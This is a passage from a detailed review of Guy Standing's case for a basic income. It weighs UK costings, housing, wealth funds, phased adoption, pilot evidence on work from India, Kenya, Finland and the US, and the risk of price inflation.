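The schemes that protect poor households do so by keeping the means tests that Standing condemns. Under Torry's £60-a-week scheme, spending on the main out-of-work benefits falls by 70%, but the share of households claiming them falls only from 15.4% to 13.1%. Most claimants would still face means tests, though they would receive much less in means-tested benefits. People who lost a claim would be better protected than they are now because the £60 a week would continue, but the scheme would fall far short of the society the book envisions, in which poor people no longer face means tests.

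Doorbraak's *The case against a basic income*, a critique from the left, argues that many of the promised benefits depend on a generous payment, while Standing defends a low one and relies on Compass's modelling to do so. Standing can answer that a low payment is a beginning. But his claims for a full basic income need evidence from schemes that pay one, and the affordable schemes pay less.

Housing is the hardest part. Rents differ so much between places that a flat payment big enough for London would be wasteful in Hull, so all these schemes keep help with rent separate. In Torry's simulation, the share of households on Housing Benefit, the means-tested help with rent, barely changes, rising from 21.9% to 22%.

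For these tenants, the poverty trap can get slightly worse. Housing Benefit fell by 65p for every extra pound of take-home pay. Leaving other benefits aside, a tenant paying basic-rate tax and National Insurance kept about 24p of each extra pound she earned, and would keep 23p with tax three points higher. A tenant who earned too little to pay tax kept 35p, and would also keep 23p because the scheme taxes her from the first pound.

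The RSA suggests exploring a "Basic Rental Income", a payment to every tenant based on local rents. It would not shrink as earnings rose, which would remove the trap, and a tax on land values could cover the extra cost. But landlords might raise rents, and owner-occupiers with low incomes would get nothing. Torry's review of the book lists housing among its unsolved problems and adds that no conceivable benefits reform would solve the housing crisis.

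### Rents and wealth funds

Standing would rather not fund a basic income from wages. He sees it as each person's share of common wealth, so he thinks the people who profit from that wealth should pay for it. His 2019 report for Labour distinguishes a basic income that replaces some benefits from a "commons dividend" that is paid on top of them as compensation for the loss of shared resources. He thinks the dividend may win support more easily, because critics couldn't say that it taxes workers to pay people who don't work. He later proposed a commons capital fund, which would collect levies on the commercial use of resources such as land and minerals, invest the money and pay everyone an equal share of the returns.

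Alaska has had a similar scheme since 1982. The state invests part of its oil revenue and pays each resident a yearly dividend, which the RSA puts at between $878 and $3,269. The dividend is so popular that politicians hardly dare change it. Britain spent its oil money as it came in, so a British fund would need another source of money.

Reed and Lansley revive the economist James Meade's 1964 proposal for an annual levy on share ownership, paid into a fund that would gradually give the public a stake in companies. A 1% levy on the hundred largest British companies would have raised about £16 billion a year at 2015 prices, more than half of it from foreign owners. They like that the fund would gain if automation raised profits at the expense of wages.

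A wealth fund could top up a basic income after about a decade, but would take far longer to pay for one in full. Suppose the fund received £16 billion a year, earned 4% after inflation and reinvested everything. It would take between ten and eleven years to reach £205 billion, enough for its returns to cover the £8.2 billion annual net cost of Reed and Lansley's larger hybrid scheme. Paying 50 million adults £60 a week entirely from returns would take a fund of £3.9 trillion, more than twice the value of those hundred companies, and about sixty years of saving.

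Governments could shorten the wait by borrowing. Prospect's *The evidence suggests universal basic income is a good idea* describes a public endowment that would borrow cheaply, invest in housing, infrastructure and shares, and fund payments of £5,000 to citizens. This works if the investments reliably earn more than the interest on the debt. Taxpayers would have to cover any shortfall, probably in a recession.

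### The route to adoption

In Chapter 12, Standing proposes building the system in tiers. The state would begin with a small social dividend beside existing benefits and raise it as money became available. It would add a stabilisation grant, larger in recessions and smaller in booms. The top tier would be social insurance for events such as illness and unemployment, which people could claim without a record of contributions. This would help the precariat a good deal, but the costings above include neither the stabilisation grant nor the wider insurance.

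An independent committee would set the level of the payment, much as central banks set interest rates, so that governments could not raise it before an election and cut it afterwards. The comparison is awkward because even a small increase would require a lot of public money. Reed and Lansley estimate that another £5 a week for everyone would cost £13.3 billion a year, while an extra penny on every rate of income tax would raise £10.4 billion. Few parliaments would let an unelected committee make decisions of that size, and it is not clear that they should.

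Standing says a proposal has to pass three tests: political feasibility, meaning enough people will support it; institutional feasibility, meaning the state can run it; and psychological feasibility, meaning people can accept the idea itself. The institutional test is the easiest, because Britain already pays child benefit and a flat-rate state pension to millions of people.

The RSA describes two ways to introduce a basic income gradually, either starting with a small payment to everybody or adding one age group at a time, beginning with pensioners and children. Torry examines starting with adults born in a single year. Standing also suggests regional basic incomes as steps towards a national one, but Torry objects that these would cause problems at the boundaries, because people living just outside a region would have an incentive to claim an address inside it. Phasing in by age avoids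 this problem because people cannot change their date of birth.

The book is weakest on political feasibility. Standing would campaign mainly on his moral arguments. Torry expects practical complaints about the existing benefits system to matter as much, and warns that the idea could disappear from politics for another generation. Neither approach offers much to households that would lose money, and under Torry's own scheme about one in six would lose more than 5% of their income. Pete Alcock, a professor of social policy, told a UK Parliament committee in 2020 that he doubted a basic income was practical and feared that pursuing it would crowd out other policies. His concern also applies to Standing's gradual route, because even a small dividend would use money that could go to childcare or social housing.

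Standing also overstates the progress basic income had made in Britain's trade unions. He prints a motion supporting it as if it had gone before the Trades Union Congress in September 2016, but Torry found that the motion appeared only in the preliminary agenda. Delegates instead debated a combined motion that mentioned basic income in the last two of its eleven paragraphs. The combined motion called for a system that would operate alongside public services and always leave people on lower incomes better off, conditions that the full replacement schemes do not meet.

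Sweeney expects adoption to depend on the results of pilots, but voters may reject a pilot, as Hamburg's did in an October 2025 referendum. That same month the Irish government decided to make its basic income for artists permanent from 2026. The scheme pays €325 a week but is restricted by occupation, so it does not meet Standing's definition of a basic income.

The Marshall Islands came much closer in November 2025, when the government began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter, or roughly $15 a week, from a trust fund. This looks like the first tier of Standing's design. But the Citizen's Income Trust says that payments from a national windfall, which the social policy scholar David Piachaud calls a "bonus", should probably not count as a basic income.

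## Would people work less, and would prices rise?

The British costings all assume that people would work as much as before. If they worked less, tax revenue would fall and the same payment would cost more. It is unclear in theory whether they would work less, because a basic income has two effects on paid hours that often oppose each other.

The payment itself lets people work less. Someone who works *h* hours at a wage of *w* has *G* + (1 − *t*)*wh* to spend, where *G* is her basic income and *t* is her effective marginal tax rate. Suppose she takes home £7 an hour and wants £210 a week. She needs to work 30 hours without a basic income, but only 20 with a basic income of £70 a week. Few people would take the whole payment as time off, but most would probably take some of it, which economists call the income effect.

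The substitution effect comes from changes in *t*. At an effective marginal tax rate of 80%, a low earner who makes an extra £100 keeps £20. If the state stopped withdrawing her benefits and she paid only the 32% that basic-rate income tax and National Insurance took when Standing wrote, she would keep £68. Extra work would pay more than three times as well. (Under the hybrid schemes, plenty of low earners would see a much smaller change.)

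Higher earners can end up keeping less of each extra pound they earn. They pay higher taxes to fund the scheme, and because they claim no means-tested benefits, they don't gain from ending the withdrawal of those benefits as earnings rise. Under Reed and Lansley's smaller hybrid scheme, a higher-rate taxpayer's marginal rate would rise from 42% to 55%, so she would keep £45 of an extra £100 instead of £58. She would also be poorer overall, which might push her to work more.

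Standing claims that total work would rise even if paid labour fell, because he counts care, volunteering and study as work. By his definition, a shop assistant who drops a shift to look after her father does less labour but no less work. Researchers can test this claim by recording how people spend their time. The claim would be wrong if recipients cut their paid hours and spent most of the freed time on leisure.

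### Villages in India, Namibia and Kenya

Standing helped run the pilot the book relies on most, which took place in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. Everyone in eight villages, about 5,500 people, received a monthly payment for 18 months, while twelve similar villages received nothing (Standing 2015, *Why Basic Income's Emancipatory Value exceeds its Monetary Value*). A ninth village, with 756 residents, received payments for a year and had its own control village. Adults got 200 rupees a month at first (about $4), and children got half as much. The payments covered about a third of subsistence.

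Standing reports that villages with a basic income had more economic activity and less debt. Debt helps explain why a payment might increase work there. Villagers often borrowed at 3% a month, which compounds to more than 40% a year, and many repaid landlords by working for them for below-market wages. A family that can avoid such a loan can take paid work elsewhere or spend more time on its own land.

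The evidence is weaker than 6,000 recipients might suggest. Everyone in a village shares the same harvest and roads, so the comparison is effectively between nine villages and thirteen. Errors in the baseline survey also meant the researchers had to rely partly on what people remembered. In *Basic Income: A Transformative Policy for India*, Davala, Jhabvala and colleagues (2015), including Standing, call their evaluation a work in progress and accept that some short-term effects may wear off.

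The Namibian pilot of 2008–09 is weaker evidence still. It covered about 1,000 people in one settlement. Its researchers reported that the share of adults earning an income rose from 44% to 55%, but because there was no control village, nobody can tell how much of that rise would have happened anyway.

The evidence from Kenya is much better. The charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in some villages a basic income for twelve years. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) surveyed them after about two years for *Universal Basic Income: Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya*. Households worked as many hours in total as households in the control villages, but they did less farm work for wages and spent more time on their own businesses, mainly shops. The number of businesses outside farming rose by 25%.

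The trial also gave some households two years' money as a lump sum. They did at least as well in business as households paid regularly, which counts against Standing's preference for regular payments, but their mental health improved less. Both results make sense where people have good uses for money but can't borrow cheaply. They are a poor guide to what a British office worker would do with £60 a week.

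### Finland and the United States

Finland came close to testing the substitution effect alone. In 2017 and 2018, the government paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people, who could not opt out. The money replaced a benefit of about the same size, so people without jobs were no richer. But they no longer had to look for work, and they kept the payment if they found a job.

Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, calculate that the average share of pay lost to tax and withdrawn benefits fell from 65.5% to 42.5% for a job paying €2,000 a month. A typical recipient who took the job therefore gained €1,150 a month instead of €690. Yet in the first year recipients worked only 1.5 days more than the control group, which averaged 49 days, and chance could easily explain the difference.

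The final evaluation came out in May 2020, three years after Standing's book. VATT, the Finnish research institute that studied the employment effects, reported in its summary, *Results of the basic income experiment*, that recipients worked 78 days between November 2017 and October 2018, six more than the control group. But the government tightened the rules for unemployment benefits in early 2018, which affected the two groups differently, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the basic income. Recipients also reported less mental strain and greater life satisfaction.

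Standing can fairly say that dropping the duty to look for work did not make people idle. But under his argument about the poverty trap, employment should have risen more. VATT's *The Finnish basic income experiment* describes the improvement in incentives as larger than any realistic national policy could offer, partly because nobody's taxes rose to pay for it. Better incentives don't give people skills, though, and many of the recipients had little schooling or had been out of work for a long time.

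Altman's start-up incubator, Y Combinator, planned the American trial that OpenResearch later ran. The trial mostly tested the income effect. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, while a control group of 2,000 received $50. The larger payment raised household income by about 40%.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues have revised the results of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) several times. In the January 2026 version, labour market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower among recipients than in the control group. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. If British households responded in the same way, a payment of £60 a week would reduce their other income by about £17,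 though this figure does not account for the tax rises that would fund the payment.

Recipients' leisure time increased the most, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, job searching or self-improvement. Recipients did not find better jobs, and their spells out of work lasted almost a month longer. This is good evidence against Standing's claim that total work would rise, at least for Americans aged 21 to 40 on low incomes. But working an hour or two less a week is far from mass idleness, and extra leisure has value for people in hard jobs.

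Other American trials found differing effects on employment, largely because most were small. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, reviewed 30 randomised trials for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. On average, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points. But half the trials had 151 recipients or fewer, and the results ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points. These larger trials deserve more weight, though one of them, in Los Angeles, lost 55% of its sample.

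Researchers at the German Institute for Economic Research published a more encouraging result in April 2025. In their trial, 122 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years and kept working about 40 hours a week, as the comparison group did. But with so few recipients, the trial could easily have missed a drop as small as the American one. Wales paid £1,600 a month before tax for two years to more than 600 young people leaving care. Evaluators are comparing them with care leavers in England, so the scheme may show whether money helps at a difficult age, but it is a poor guide to how a whole workforce would respond.

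All these payments had an end date, and people may hesitate to leave a job for money that will stop. Permanent schemes avoid this problem. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found that Alaska's dividend left overall employment unchanged and increased part-time work, but the dividend is small ($1,606 in 2019). When Mexico extended its public pension to all older people, employment fell significantly only among the poorest quarter, according to *The unintended effects of universalizing social pensions* (2026). A flat payment makes the biggest difference to people with the least money, so they are the most likely to work less.

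### Can a pilot test a right?

In *Basic Income Pilots* (2021), which develops the book's appendix, Standing argues that the case for a basic income is ethical and so does not need evidence from pilots. He compares people who demand such evidence to apologists for slavery who said nobody had shown that emancipation would benefit the economy. He still thinks pilots are useful for answering practical objections, such as the claim that a basic income would make people lazy.

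Standing is right that no experiment can show whether people are entitled to a share of common wealth. But his comparison with slavery is overstated. Freeing a slave is right whatever happens to production, whereas the size of a basic income depends on what taxes can raise, and therefore partly on how much people work. Pilots can also provide evidence for the claim that a basic income makes people lazy, if they can provide evidence against it.

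When OpenResearch published its results, Standing (2024) argued in *A US Basic Income Experiment that Wasn't* that the trial hadn't tested a basic income. It paid only people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes, one per household and about 50 in each county. These limits matter because a trial that pays scattered individuals can't detect effects that spread through a community. In a Canadian experiment in the 1970s, for example, teenagers in families that received payments were less likely to drop out of school, and so were their classmates from other families.

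His other objections are weaker. Recipients' employment did rise during the trial, as he says, but it rose more in the control group, and the trial measured that difference. He objects that the study did not count care as work, but the time diaries did record childcare. He also suggests that filling in the diaries might account for the lost working time, which can't explain the gap if both groups filled them in.

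Standing's point about lost benefits is more serious, because some recipients may have worked less to stop the payment from pushing them over the income limit for other help. The organisers excluded people in subsidised housing and households receiving certain disability benefits, and a new law in Illinois protected food aid, childcare support and several other benefits. In Texas, though, only health insurance for the poor and help with energy bills were protected. Some of the fall in work could therefore come from means-testing.

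Standing was also responding to the July 2024 figures, when the estimated fall in participation was 2.0 percentage points, according to OpenResearch's summary page, *NBER Working Paper: Employment*. Later revisions roughly doubled that estimate.

Standing is much less strict about trials with results he likes. His 2021 article reports that full-time employment rose from 28% to 40% among recipients in a trial in Stockton, California, and from 32% to 37% in the control group. That trial paid 125 people in poorer neighbourhoods. His 2024 critique cites two other American trials that found no loss of employment, though one paid only new mothers. His list of articles includes a 2021 interview whose headline says experiments in Canada, Finland and the USA contradict the idea that a basic income discourages work. None of those experiments paid everyone, and the Canadian one reduced payments as income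 rose.

Standing's argument would be stronger if he applied one standard to all the trials. He could accept the American result as evidence about the income effect and point out that $1,000 a month is several times what he proposes. He also objects that selecting recipients at random conflicts with universality, but researchers can select whole villages at random and pay everyone in them, as the Kenyan trial did.

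### Would prices rise?

One objection to basic income is that if everyone has more money to spend, sellers will raise their prices and the gain will disappear. Standing replies that producers will meet the higher demand by making more. How right he is depends on where the money comes from and what people buy with it.

A basic income funded by tax mostly moves spending from one household to another. Total demand rises only to the extent that receivers spend more of each extra pound than payers would have. Suppose a scheme moves £40 billion a year, after subtracting the extra tax each household pays from its basic income. If receivers spend 90p of each extra pound and payers would have spent 60p, demand rises by 30p for each pound moved, or £12 billion in total. This is about 0.4% of a £3 trillion economy, roughly the size of Britain's. Some prices might go up, but a central bank could offset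 a rise in demand of that size.

If the government created the £40 billion as new money instead, nobody would have to cut back, and demand would rise by £36 billion at first. If workers and machines were idle, businesses would meet much of this demand by producing more. If the economy were already near capacity, the extra demand would mostly raise prices, and each new round of payments would add to the pressure.

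Mitchell accuses Standing of ignoring this risk. He argues that a government facing inflation would have to let unemployment rise, so people who want jobs would go without them because of a policy that supports people who don't. He also warns that output would suffer if a huge number of people stopped working. The point about unemployment is fair, since a basic income has no equivalent of the reserve of paid jobs in his job guarantee. His warning about output is less convincing, because he also calls Standing's proposed payments a pittance, and few people would give up their jobs for so little.

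Standing claims that food prices probably fell in the Indian villages because farmers grew more. This is possible, but nine villages are a small part of a regional food market, and prices also depend on the weather and on what traders pay in nearby towns.

The Kenyan evidence is stronger. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households across 653 villages. The money equalled over 15% of the local economy, and none of it came from local taxes, so it resembled new money more than a tax-funded basic income. Even so, the researchers found "minimal price inflation", and households that received nothing also gained. Each dollar raised local output by about $2.50. In GiveDirectly's basic income trial, Banerjee and colleagues also found no clear change in consumer prices, although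 their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful rise.

These results are reassuring about food and everyday goods in places with spare capacity. But village shops can bring in more stock from the next town, while a national scheme would increase demand in every town at once. The gain in output is even less likely to carry over to a national scheme, because taxpayers would have less to spend. Standing nevertheless uses similar figures from other cash transfers to argue that a basic income would raise total incomes by more than it costs. *Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium* (2026) uses a mathematical model for such questions because experiments are too small to answer them, but its results depend partly on its assumptions about people's attitudes to work.

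Standing's reply fails where supply can't grow. In Kenya, residents' estimates of what their land was worth rose by more than the payments they had received, though they had not acquired more land. Some of the increase reflected new buildings and other improvements, and some probably reflected a belief that the same land would now sell for more. Likewise, if tenants in a crowded British city can all pay £20 a week more and nobody builds new homes, they will compete for the same flats, and landlords will collect part of the money.
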